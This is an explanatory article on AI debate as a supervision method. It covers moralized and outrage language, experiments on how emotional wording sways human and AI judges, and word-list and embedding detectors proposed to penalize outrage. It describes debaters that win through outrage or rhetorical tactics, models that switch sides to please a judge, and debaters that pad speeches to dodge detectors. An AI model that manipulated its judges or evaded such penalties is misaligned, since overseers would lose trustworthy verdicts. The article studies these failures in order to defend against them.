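# Automatic detection and penalizing of moralized and outrage language in AI debate

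## AI debate, moralized language and the framing of tradeoffs as unthinkable

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two AI debaters argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Developers can then use the verdict as a reward to train the debaters. A debater can win by making the other side's position look shameful to consider, without showing that it is wrong. Automatically detecting and penalizing moralized language is a proposed safeguard against this tactic.

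### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe debate as a game in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each learns to maximize its own chance of winning.

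Their paper gives the simple example of choosing where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of passports beforehand. The exchange also stays short because it follows a single line of objection and leaves out other considerations, such as beaches and prices. If both debaters are strong and each has made its best move, that one line is evidence about which answer the full set of arguments would support.

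All of this depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. Where it holds, the opponent of a lying debater should be able to find the weak point, so honesty becomes the winning strategy for both debaters.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, offers an analogy for how much a weak judge could gain from debate. Let H be a quick check the judge can run on a question q. Alone, the judge can only compute H(q). If a debater can supply evidence x, the judge can confirm any answer for which some x exists with H(q, x) = 1. If an opponent can reply, the first debater wins only if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every possible reply y. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of rounds can grow polynomially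 with the size of the question, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

For example, a debater might state how many primes there are up to some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half, and they repeat the process until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime.

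Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images. An image classifier given six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the six pixels, and the liar had to commit to its false answer in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Later experiments often assign the sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, the models had to argue for the right answer exactly half the time. Some research now also focuses on using the verdict as a training signal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) evaluates debate mainly as a way to label rewards when the supervisor is weaker than the system it supervises.

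### Questions without an answer key

Suppose a hospital board spends $1,000,000 a year on one patient's treatment, and the same money would vaccinate 20,000 children. Should the board move the money? Some parts of this question, like the prime count, may have a factual answer. For example, a study or a health register may settle a disagreement about how many of the children would otherwise fall ill. But two debaters who accept every such figure can still disagree about how much weight to give a patient already in the hospital's care relative to children whom nobody can yet name. That disagreement does not come down to a single fact that the judge can check.

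Without a known answer, the judge's mistakes are also hard to detect. A developer who trains debaters on mathematics can compare the verdicts with known solutions and notice if judges keep favoring the more indignant speaker, but the hospital question has no known solution. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with feedback from an AI judge, says that in subjective domains, which lack an objective anchor, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell plausible or flattering arguments from sound ones. Developers can hardly leave such questions out, either. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) observes that many of the tasks people want AI systems to do have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, so a human has to check the output.

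Irving and colleagues anticipated some of this. They asked whether debate could move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with, and left the question to future experiments. They also described a case very close to this one, in which a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and the opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading. One exposed flaw is enough to lose under their rules, but they feared that the judge would still believe the emotional point.

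Researchers began to run debates of this kind in 2025. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, with four language models as debaters and a weaker model as judge. The researchers first asked each model directly which side it took, then described a judge with the opposite leanings and let the model choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favor. They were more persuasive when they argued for their original view, although a second AI evaluator rated their arguments for the other view as clearer and more relevant. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a marked advantage in all but one pairing of models.

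Carro and colleagues could not compute the judge's accuracy because the questions had no correct answers, but they could measure its consistency. When the debaters argued simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a given question in 84.5% of the repeated debates on average, whichever models were arguing. They take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its choices. For anyone worried about outraged debaters, this is only slightly reassuring, because a judge that resists indignation in this way would resist good reasons just as much. The debaters had also not been trained to win, so they had no chance to learn which wording worked.

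Contested factual claims are an easier case because they have an answer even when people disagree strongly. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with skeptical views on COVID-19, to judge claims that experts had checked against the scientific literature. In the debate condition, one copy of a model argued that the claim was true and another copy argued that it was false. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one side, which was right half the time.

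| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped mainstream and skeptical judges by about the same amount, but its advantage over consultancy was clear for the mainstream judges and not statistically significant for the skeptical ones. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges. A later experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), found a larger gain for people, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% on their prior beliefs to 57.61% after debate. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one condition, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short of statistical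 significance.

So debate can move people from their prior beliefs toward the correct answer when a question has one. None of these experiments varied how moralized the speeches were, and the two that measured accuracy could do so only because their questions had correct answers.

### Moral words, moral emotion, outrage and moralization

Discussions of moral rhetoric often use one name for four kinds of language. They overlap, but a program that detects one will miss many cases of the others.

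| Kind | What makes a passage an instance | Example from the hospital debate |
|---|---|---|
| Moral words | It contains a word for a moral matter, whatever the purpose | "The minutes record a discussion of fairness." |
| Moral-emotional language | Its words express a moral judgment and an emotion together | "The plan is disgraceful." |
| Moral outrage | It shows anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, with blame or a wish to punish | "They looked at a sick girl and saw an invoice. Vote them all out." |
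| Moralization | It uses a moral value to support a demand or position | "We should keep paying, because we gave her our word." |

The distinction between moral and moral-emotional words comes from research on social media. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) compared an existing dictionary of moral words with one of emotional words. They classed the 159 words that appeared in both, such as "hate", as moral-emotional. Another 329 words, such as "duty", appeared only in the moral dictionary, and 819, such as "fear", appeared only in the emotional one. To check these groups, they showed 50 people unlabelled sets of words from each and asked which set best combined morality and emotion; 76% picked the moral-emotional set.

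Outrage is a state of the speaker, so a word list captures it only indirectly. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues counted a message as outrage only if it met three conditions: the writer has feelings in response to a perceived violation of their own morals; the feelings are emotions such as anger, disgust and contempt; and the writer blames someone or something, holds them responsible or wants to punish them. A message that expresses only fear or sadness does not count, although those emotions are also negative. The invoice example in the table meets all three conditions without a word as strong as "disgraceful".

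Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, define moralization as invoking moral values to justify a demand or a position, and they labelled thousands of German passages using this definition. Moralizing language can be calm, as in one of their examples, "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals." The demand can also be implied, as when someone makes the case for equal pay by saying only that women earn less than men although the constitution guarantees equality.

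Moral vocabulary alone is weak evidence that a passage moralizes. Becker and colleagues contrast two passages about child poverty. In one, the writer attacks a mayor for staying silent about it while championing prestige projects, and calls for politicians to answer for the waste. The other reports that researchers collected data on child poverty and on how politicians talk about it. Both contain the morally loaded term, but only the first moralizes. Every passage in their collection contained at least one word from a moral dictionary, yet neutral references to values, like the second passage, clearly outnumbered moralizations.

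### Treating a comparison as a disgrace

A debater can use any of these kinds of language and still help the judge compare the options. Unthinkability framing hinders that comparison by presenting an option as something no decent person would consider, so that the judge dismisses it without examining it.

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) explains the psychology behind treating tradeoffs as unthinkable. It defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendent significance, which rules out trading it against ordinary goods. Life, justice and loyalty are common examples. A taboo tradeoff sets a sacred value against a secular one, such as money or convenience. A tragic tradeoff sets two sacred values against each other, as when two patients need the only available organ. The paper uses the phrase "To compare is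 to destroy" for the idea that merely considering a taboo tradeoff is an offense, because a person who puts a price on a friendship has already shown what kind of friend they are.

They tested the idea with a story about a hospital. Each of 228 participants read one of eight versions. In four of them, Robert, an administrator, could either save a five-year-old named Johnny with a $1,000,000 liver transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. Some participants read that he found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that he decided only after long thought. Participants then rated his decision on scales that the researchers combined into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

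| Robert's decision about the $1,000,000 | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Kept the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |

In the top row, which matters most here, Robert did what participants wanted in both cases, and his hesitation alone more than doubled their outrage. The other four versions were tragic because he had to choose between Johnny and another sick child. In those versions, average outrage was lower after a slow decision (3.18) than after a quick one (4.37).

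A debater who argues for the vaccinations is in Robert's position, because the case for moving the money is a comparison and each sentence of rebuttal prolongs it. If judges react to debaters as these participants reacted to Robert, a debater can make rebuttal count against its opponent without saying anything false, which weakens the asymmetry that debate relies on. This is an inference, since the participants were people judging a fictional administrator, and an AI judge may react differently.

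What counts as taboo also depends on the audience and on how the tradeoff is described. In another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, proposals to buy and sell votes, organs or adoption rights angered socialists, liberals and conservatives, but barely annoyed libertarians. Tetlock and Oppenheimer (2008) add in *The boundaries of the thinkable* that merely asking a community why its sacred value is special makes a person seem "dim-witted or ill-intentioned". Yet Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo tradeoff once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. The hospital question, for example, is a choice between money and a life if the speaker mentions only the budget, but between lives and lives if the speaker also mentions the deaths the vaccinations would prevent.

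Refusing to compare is not always a mistake. A judge who dismisses vote-buying in a second has probably lost nothing. The trouble is that the same refusal is available to any debater who can attach a sacred value to its side, whether or not the option deserves a hearing. Here is a plain speech against moving the hospital's money:

> The board should keep funding the treatment. Without it the patient will probably die within the year, and the hospital promised to continue it when she enrolled. The estimate of illness prevented assumes that none of the 20,000 children would get the vaccine elsewhere, but the county clinic already offers it free. If half of them would go there, the benefit falls by half.

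And here is an outraged one:

> It is disgraceful that this board is even discussing the price of a girl's life. Only people without a conscience could compare her with a line in a budget. Anyone who wants to weigh this up should be ashamed and should never be trusted with a patient again.

Both speeches support the same decision. An opponent can answer the plain speech by finding out how many children the county clinic reaches. The plain speech does moralize in Becker and colleagues' sense, since it rests partly on a promise, but the promise is one consideration among others. The outraged speech makes no claim about the vaccinations, and an opponent who brings them up does what the speaker condemned. The proposed remedy is a program that detects moral-emotional and outrage language in each speech and reduces the debater's reward in proportion to how much it finds.

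## What moral and outraged wording does to judges

Penalizing moralized language is worth the drawbacks only if such language wins debates that the arguments alone would have lost. Most of the evidence for the influence of such language comes from social media studies that count how often people share a message. Much less comes from studies of people or AI models that have to reach a verdict.

### Sharing on social media

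The best-known figure comes from the 2017 study in which Brady and colleagues compiled their list of moral-emotional words. In 563,312 Twitter messages about same-sex marriage, gun control and climate change, each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets. The increases compound, so four such words would be associated with roughly twice as many retweets. They called this moral contagion and found it stronger among users with the same political leaning than between users with opposing ones.

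Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results from the original data and then applied the method to six other collections of tweets. Without controls, moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of them, on COVID-19 and on the Mueller report. In tweets about #MeToo, each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 9% less sharing. The COVID-19 association disappeared once they added the original study's controls, such as follower count.

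Burton and colleagues also counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet, which should have no bearing on sharing. More of these letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and the letter count fitted the data better than the count of moral-emotional words in five. A large collection of posts can evidently produce impressive correlations without any causal link. They did not conclude that moral contagion is unreal, and noted that laboratory work seems to support it.

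*Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) replied with a preregistered replication on 849,266 messages, which found 15% more sharing per moral-emotional word. It also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories and found an average association of 12% (95% interval 6% to 19%), somewhat smaller than the original study suggested. These results are correlational, but *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) concludes from experiments that moral-emotional language does affect people's intention to share.

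Results also vary a lot around the average. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (Li, Wang and Cao, 2025) studied 189,872 posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. It counted moral-emotional words per 100 characters, so its figures are not directly comparable with those above.

| Subject of the controversy | Change in reposts for one more moral-emotional word per 100 characters |
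|---|---|
| Conduct of frontline officials, such as police officers | +33.7% |
| Education policy | +3.7% |
| Gender-based violence | −15.6% |

The small effect for education faded once Li and colleagues limited the influence of very active accounts. They suggest that moral-emotional language spreads best when readers can blame a particular person. That would fit the outraged speech in the hospital debate, which turns a budget question into one about people without a conscience. But they sorted events by topic and did not measure whom readers blamed.

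### Why sharing is not persuasion

A person who retweets an indignant message may have agreed with it for years, so the retweet doesn't show that the message persuaded them. Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel, in *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*, explain the spread of moralized content by users' motivations, what catches their attention and the design of the platform. People share partly to show which group they belong to, and likes and ranking algorithms reward them for it. A debate judge has no followers to impress and has to read both speeches to the end, so most of these influences are absent. The people who post are also an unusual group. Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht (2024), in *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging*, point out that 10% of users wrote 80% of tweets.

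Outrage seems less effective when researchers measure outcomes other than sharing. *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of more than a million posts that linked to Change.org petitions. Outrage helped the posts spread but did not always bring signatures. *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media* reports that tweets with more moral and moral-emotional words drew more hate speech in the replies.

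Brady and Van Bavel found that moral-emotional messages also hurt the partisans who shared them. Other people saw these partisans as more committed to their own side, but less open-minded and less worthy of conversation with the other side. A judge who reacted this way would trust an outraged debater less.

### Experiments with readers and jurors

To test whether wording changes a judgment, an experimenter has to hold the argument fixed and vary the tone. Chen and Eger (2025) came close in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*. They collected 250 pairs of English or German arguments, most of them from parliamentary debates. The arguments in each pair took the same side of the same question, but only one was emotional. GPT-4o then rewrote the emotional argument more calmly and the calm one more emotionally. Raters who checked a sample gave the rewrites 4.5 out of 5 for keeping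 the content. Five people compared each pair, and the researchers recorded whether the preference followed the emotion.

Extra emotion made no difference in more than half of the comparisons. In the parliamentary debates, it helped an argument more often than it hurt, by 8 percentage points on average. In arguments from an online portal, it helped about as often as it hurt. In a set of German arguments on subjects such as health, law and finance, it hurt in 30% of comparisons and helped in 14%, perhaps because those subjects called for factual evidence. The hospital question is both a political quarrel and a matter of health and finance, so it is unclear from these results whether emotion would help or hurt there.

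Chen and Eger varied emotion in general, and outrage may be less persuasive than the average emotion. They cite earlier work by Greschner and Klinger in which joy and pride made arguments more convincing and anger made them less convincing. Unlike debate judges, Chen and Eger's readers never had to choose between opposing answers.

Mock trials are closer to the task of reaching a verdict. In *Words Matter* (Healy, Miller and Yang, 2025), 273 people read about a woman suing a chemical company over her cancer, then read a closing statement from her lawyer that described the company in either negative or positive terms. Readers of the negative versions rated the likelihood that the company had caused the cancer at 70.0 out of 100 on average, against 58.9 for readers of the positive ones, and their verdicts differed too. The gap was large when the statements gave concrete details (72.2 against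 53.0), but small and not statistically significant when they used abstract language (64.5 against 59.0).

That is a large effect, but tone may not have caused it. The negative and concrete version accused the company of destroying documents and hiding test results. Healy and colleagues acknowledge that jurors may have reacted to these accusations more than to the style. The company's lawyer also had no chance to reply, so the experiment resembles consultancy more than debate.

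Hostile feeling can also affect how jurors read the evidence. *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like* describes three civil cases in which mock jurors who felt more negatively toward a defendant agreed more with the plaintiff's evidence, even evidence unrelated to the defendant's behavior. They were also more likely to find the defendant liable, while believing that they had decided on the facts. These findings are correlational, but if outrage affects AI judges in the same way, their written reasons would mention only evidence, and a developer who read them would find nothing wrong.

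### What AI models write when they try to persuade

AI-written arguments already contain many moral words. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) reanalysed an Anthropic experiment in which people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus were about as persuasive as human-written ones but used more moral words, both positive ones about care or fairness and negative ones about harm or cheating.

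Carrasco-Farré found no difference in emotional content. But the measure adds points for positive words and subtracts them for negative ones, so a text full of both can look neutral. The analysis also only compared the texts and did not test whether the moral words helped persuade people. The models may have been persuasive for some other reason, such as better evidence.

Moral vocabulary is also very different from outrage, and models seem to be fairly polite by default. *AI Argues Differently* (2025) describes AI-written arguments as explicitly respectful toward others and positive in tone. Stafford notes in *Language models are persuasive* that when Lin and colleagues had models try to change voters' minds, the models relied most on civility and evidence, although they had been told to make a respectful case based on arguments.

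Debate does not necessarily make AI models' language more emotional. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) had AI agents with different personas argue over 131 moral dilemmas about relationships. Emotional appeals and appeals to the speaker's credibility both became less common as the debates went on, even as the agents grew more confident. This is mildly good news for anyone who uses such models as debaters without further training. It is weak evidence about a debater trained for thousands of rounds on a judge's verdicts, because training would reinforce outrage if outrage won.

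### How AI judges react to emotional appeals

Chen and Eger also gave their argument pairs to 11 language models. Overall, the models behaved much like people. Most kept the same preference in more than half of the comparisons, and for all but one model, emotion helped more often than it hurt. But the models were little better than chance at predicting which arguments people would find more or less convincing with added emotion. When the prompt included a sample answer that mentioned a logical fallacy, emotion hurt more often than it helped for two of the models.

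*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested 20 newer models across 432,000 decisions. The models played jurors of varying political views in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. For most models, the statement left about 70–80% of verdicts unchanged. Fifteen of the 20 became harsher on average after reading it, but the average changes were small, ranging from 0.55 points milder to 0.59 points harsher on a 0–15 severity scale. Some simulated jurors took remorse as an admission of guilt, and others treated a moving speech as a reason to check the evidence more closely.

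Wu mainly compares verdicts with and without a defendant's statement, so a changed verdict may reflect a new excuse or an inconsistency in the defendant's story rather than emotion. A second analysis used a practicing lawyer's ratings of how strong the emotion in each statement was. When the emotion was stronger, a modest majority of the models gave milder verdicts, and some others, including Claude Haiku 4.5, gave harsher ones. A match between the backgrounds of juror and defendant mattered more than emotion or remorse. The defendants were also asking for sympathy, whereas an outraged debater tries to turn the judge against an opponent.

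An AI judge may be more reliable when an opponent can reply. Rahman and colleagues tested GPT-4o and a smaller model as judges, and both lost a lot of accuracy when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer. Their accuracy was more stable with two debaters, although GPT-4o was still sensitive to which side spoke first.

A developer wants a judge that is open to argument as well as stable. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) says that AI systems used as legal decision-makers must be open to the parties' arguments without being swayed by an advocate's skill.

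### Rhetorical tactics in AI debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of manipulative style in AI debate. It used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both presented the scene, made their arguments, and then gave rebuttals. Neither could invent facts.

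Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, for a total of 68 debates. In each altered debate, one side used one of four tactics in its argument and rebuttal. The side using the tactic was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the researchers could separate the tactic's effect from the effect of arguing for the truth. Then 369 people each read one debate and named the culprit, with a small bonus for a correct answer.

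Liu and colleagues model the log-odds that a judge picks side A as α + βX, where X is 1 if side A uses a tactic, −1 if side B does, and 0 if neither does. They calculate the shift as ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)], where σ converts log-odds into a probability. Across all four tactics, the shift was 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, which would give that side about 58.6% of the wins in otherwise even debates.

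| Tactic | What the debater did | Shift in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Placed information so as to fix an early impression | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and added a supporting reason | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |
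| All four together | | 8.6 (2.9 to 14.2) |

The combined result is statistically significant, but the results for individual tactics are not, because too few people saw each tactic. The data also contain no evidence that one tactic works better than another.

Two features of the design probably make the shift larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. First, the researchers showed every altered debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one moved toward the side with the tactic and none moved away. They rewrote the rest until they passed. Second, they rewrote one side's speeches without changing the other's, so the opponent never got to point out the fallacy or the padding, which partly removed the safeguard that debate relies on.

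Noticing the tactic might have helped people resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified the side using it chose that side 48% of the time, against 63% for everyone else. This comparison isn't experimental, so the difference may instead arise because careful readers are better both at spotting tricks and at resisting them. People who cited physical evidence in their explanations were right more often than the others (77% against 46%).

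Speaking order mattered about as much as the tactics. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. Halving that difference, as the formula for the tactics does, gives an effect of about 11 points. Balancing the order is also simpler than policing style, so a developer with limited time might start there.

Outrage was not among the four tactics, and the researchers left out stories about serious crimes, which removed much of what a debater could have been outraged about. They also told the debaters which tactic to use, so the study cannot show whether training would produce that tactic. The results support the general worry that style can beat substance in front of human judges, but they don't measure how much outrage would add.

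### The likely size of the effect

None of these researchers ran the experiment that would settle how outraged wording affects judges. In that experiment, judges would see the same debate with either a plain or an outraged version of one speech, and the opponent could respond to the version it faced. The 12% figure measures sharing, which is a different behavior from judging. The 8.6-point figure from the detective debates is more relevant, but it comes from other tactics and from debates that the researchers selected for their effect.

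My best reading of the evidence would be a modest average effect that changes direction with the judge and the subject.

Emotional wording seems to help debaters on political subjects and hurt them on factual subjects or with suspicious judges. Even a small advantage could matter in training, because a debater that wins slightly more often when it is indignant will get steadily more reward for indignation. But if a judge is already less persuaded by outraged arguments, its verdicts will discourage them without any added penalty, so developers would need to test their own judge before deciding how large a penalty to set.

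## Detection by word lists

The simplest detector counts words. A developer draws up a list of moral or outraged words, and a program looks up every word of a speech in it. If m of the speech's n words are on the list, the detector score is

D = m / n

A speech with no listed words scores 0, and a speech that consisted of nothing else would score 1.

If the list contains only "disgrace", "fairness" and "harm", then "It is a disgrace to put a price on a child's life" has one match in twelve words, so D = 1/12, or about 0.08. "The report defines fairness and harm as used in the statute" has two matches in eleven words, so D = 2/11, or about 0.18. The second sentence only describes a document, yet a penalty proportional to D would be more than twice as large for it as for the first, which expresses outrage.

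The score also depends on how the program matches and counts words. The outraged speech in the hospital debate opens with "It is disgraceful", but it scores 0 on this list if the program requires exact matches. If the program accepts any word that begins with "disgrace", the speech scores 1/48. Many programs also delete very common words, such as "the" and "to", before counting. This raises the scores of the two example sentences to 1/5 and 2/6, so a penalty weight that suits one version of the program would be far too harsh or too mild for another.

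Dividing by n keeps long speeches from scoring higher merely for being long. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the number of matches in 6,800 Reddit posts about family conflicts rose with the length of the post, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.98 depending on the list. Dividing by length removed these strong relationships. But it also lets a debater easily halve its score by doubling the length of its speech with unlisted words.

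### How researchers built the main lists

Most of the lists in use are based on moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral intuitions into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A list assigns words to these foundations, often separating words that describe upholding a foundation ("protect") from words that describe violating it ("cruel"). The program returns a score for each foundation, so a developer who wants a single D has to combine the scores.

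| List | Size | How its makers chose the words | How a text gets its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Dictionary | 295 words and word stems | A few experts consulted thesauruses and each other | Matches divided by all words |
| Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0 | 2,103 words | Experts picked typical words, software suggested similar ones, and the experts approved or rejected them | Matches divided by all words |
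| Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary | More than 3,200 words | Hundreds of ordinary readers highlighted passages in news articles | Average weight of the matched words |
| Moral-emotional list of Brady and colleagues | 159 words | The researchers kept the words that a moral and an emotional dictionary had in common | Number of matches in a message |

Unlike the others, the extended dictionary bases its word weights on highlighting by readers, who each looked for one foundation at a time. "Suffer" has a weight of 0.32 for care because readers looking for care highlighted 32% of its appearances. The program adds up the weights and divides by the number of matched words, ignoring all other words. A speech whose only listed word is "suffer" therefore scores 0.32 on care at any length. Padding it with unlisted words would not lower the score, but padding it with listed words that have a low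 weight for care would.

The three dictionaries share a theory, but their words differ considerably. Nguyen and colleagues compared them, using a version of the original dictionary that lists full words instead of stems. Fewer than half of the original's words appear in the second version, and almost 90% of the words in the extended version appear in neither of the others.

Some entries are also poorly suited to detecting moralized speech. The original dictionary lists "benefit" under care, so it matches the remark "the benefit falls by half" in the plain speech from the hospital debate. The second version puts "nurse" and "mother" under care and "father" under authority. In the extended version, "pocket" and "income" are among the words with the highest weights for care, presumably because of the news stories in which readers saw them. A calm discussion of a hospital's budget could contain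 matches for all three versions.

The moral-emotional list is closer to the language a debate penalty is meant to target, because its words convey both emotion and morality. But its 159 words can cover only a fraction of the ways to express contempt.

### Comparing meanings instead of counting words

Embedding methods don't need exact matches. They turn each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Distributed dictionary representation (DDR) averages the vectors of a few seed words for a foundation, such as "kindness", "compassion", "cruel" and "hurt" for care, into one vector c, and the vectors of all the words in the speech into another vector d. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, c·d / (|c||d|), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. "Callous" can therefore raise the score even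 though it isn't a seed word. A newer method, contextualized construct representation (CCR), embeds whole sentences and compares them with statements from psychological questionnaires, such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed".

Neither method obviously solves the problem of the statute sentence. That sentence is about fairness and harm, so its vector should lie fairly close to the vectors for those concepts, however the speaker uses the words.

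DDR has sometimes done worse than counting words. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments that people had labelled for moral foundations. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random text with a given foundation higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. DDR reached only 0.51 to 0.59, and all three dictionaries did better.

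A related measure did somewhat better on an easier distinction. *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026) describes an embedding score for whether politicians appeal to evidence or to intuition. The researchers checked it against 252 people's ratings of 1,300 short parliamentary passages. The AUC was 0.59 for evidence, 0.68 for intuition and 0.72 for a score that combined them. Because the raters often disagreed about single passages, the researchers analyzed only averages over many texts. A debate penalty cannot use such averages because each speech needs its own score.

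### Six instruments on the same manifestos

If these instruments all measured moral language, they should at least rank texts in roughly the same order. Stecker and Hopp (2025) tested this in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, using 810 election manifestos from 324 parties in 29 countries. The manifestos were in English, German, Dutch or Spanish, and the non-English ones were also available in English translation. They scored all 961,455 sentences for every foundation with six instruments (the three moral foundations dictionaries, DDR, CCR and MoralBERT, a language model fine-tuned on labelled social media posts), then averaged each instrument's scores over each manifesto.

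DDR scores averaged 0.43, while the averages for the other five instruments were between 0.04 and 0.06. That difference alone would be harmless, since a developer can rescale a score, but the instruments also ranked the manifestos differently, which is more serious. Stecker and Hopp measured this with Kendall's τ, which is based on how often two instruments rank a pair of manifestos the same way. It is 1 if they always agree, −1 if they always disagree and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. On the English texts, nearly all the values were close to 0. The notable exception was the original dictionary and its second version, which expands it. CCR also agreed slightly with MoralBERT and with the extended dictionary.

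These figures average the instruments' agreement on each foundation. If one instrument labels a sentence as care and another labels it as fairness, they count as disagreeing even though both detected moral language. A developer who merged the foundations into a single D might therefore see better agreement. Manifestos are also formal documents written by committees, and Stecker and Hopp leave open whether their results apply to speeches.

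They then compared scores across languages. A manifesto scored with the German instrument should rank about the same as its English translation scored with the English one. For the original dictionary, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0 to just above 0.5, and the German word list did especially badly on authority and sanctity. Bad translations of the list or the manifestos could explain this, as could real differences in how the languages express morality. CCR's correlations varied less and were mostly around 0.6. The paper's account of DDR is inconsistent, since it reports most of the correlations as above 0.6 but later calls DDR the method that converged least.

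Finally, Stecker and Hopp asked whether the choice of instrument would change a researcher's conclusions. Political scientists have long wondered whether conservative and progressive parties appeal to different moral foundations. For 92 manifestos, Stecker and Hopp had expert ratings of the party's position on a scale from green, alternative and libertarian to traditionalist, authoritarian and nationalist.

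| Instrument | Result on the English texts |
|---|---|
| Original dictionary and second version | More traditionalist parties use less fairness language |
| CCR | More traditionalist parties use more fairness language |
| Extended dictionary and DDR | Mostly no relationship between ideology and any foundation |
| MoralBERT | A relationship for a few foundations |

The original dictionary gave opposite results in different languages. Its translated versions linked traditionalism to more care language in Dutch- and German-speaking countries, while the English version linked it to less in English-speaking countries. Stecker and Hopp acknowledge that this could reflect real differences between the countries' politics.

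Other researchers have run into the same difficulty. Wang and Inbar cite earlier work on American speeches and party platforms in which the link between ideology and moral language depended on which dictionary was used. Nguyen and colleagues repeated a study of Reddit posts about family and marriage. The original study used the second dictionary and found that every foundation except fairness was prominent. Using a classifier they had trained, Nguyen and colleagues found that only loyalty was.

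The fairness result is the most troubling one for debate. Suppose one debater defends a traditionalist answer and the other a progressive one, and each talks about fairness the way parties on its side do. The developer's choice of instrument could then determine which debater receives the larger penalty.

### Word lists against trained coders

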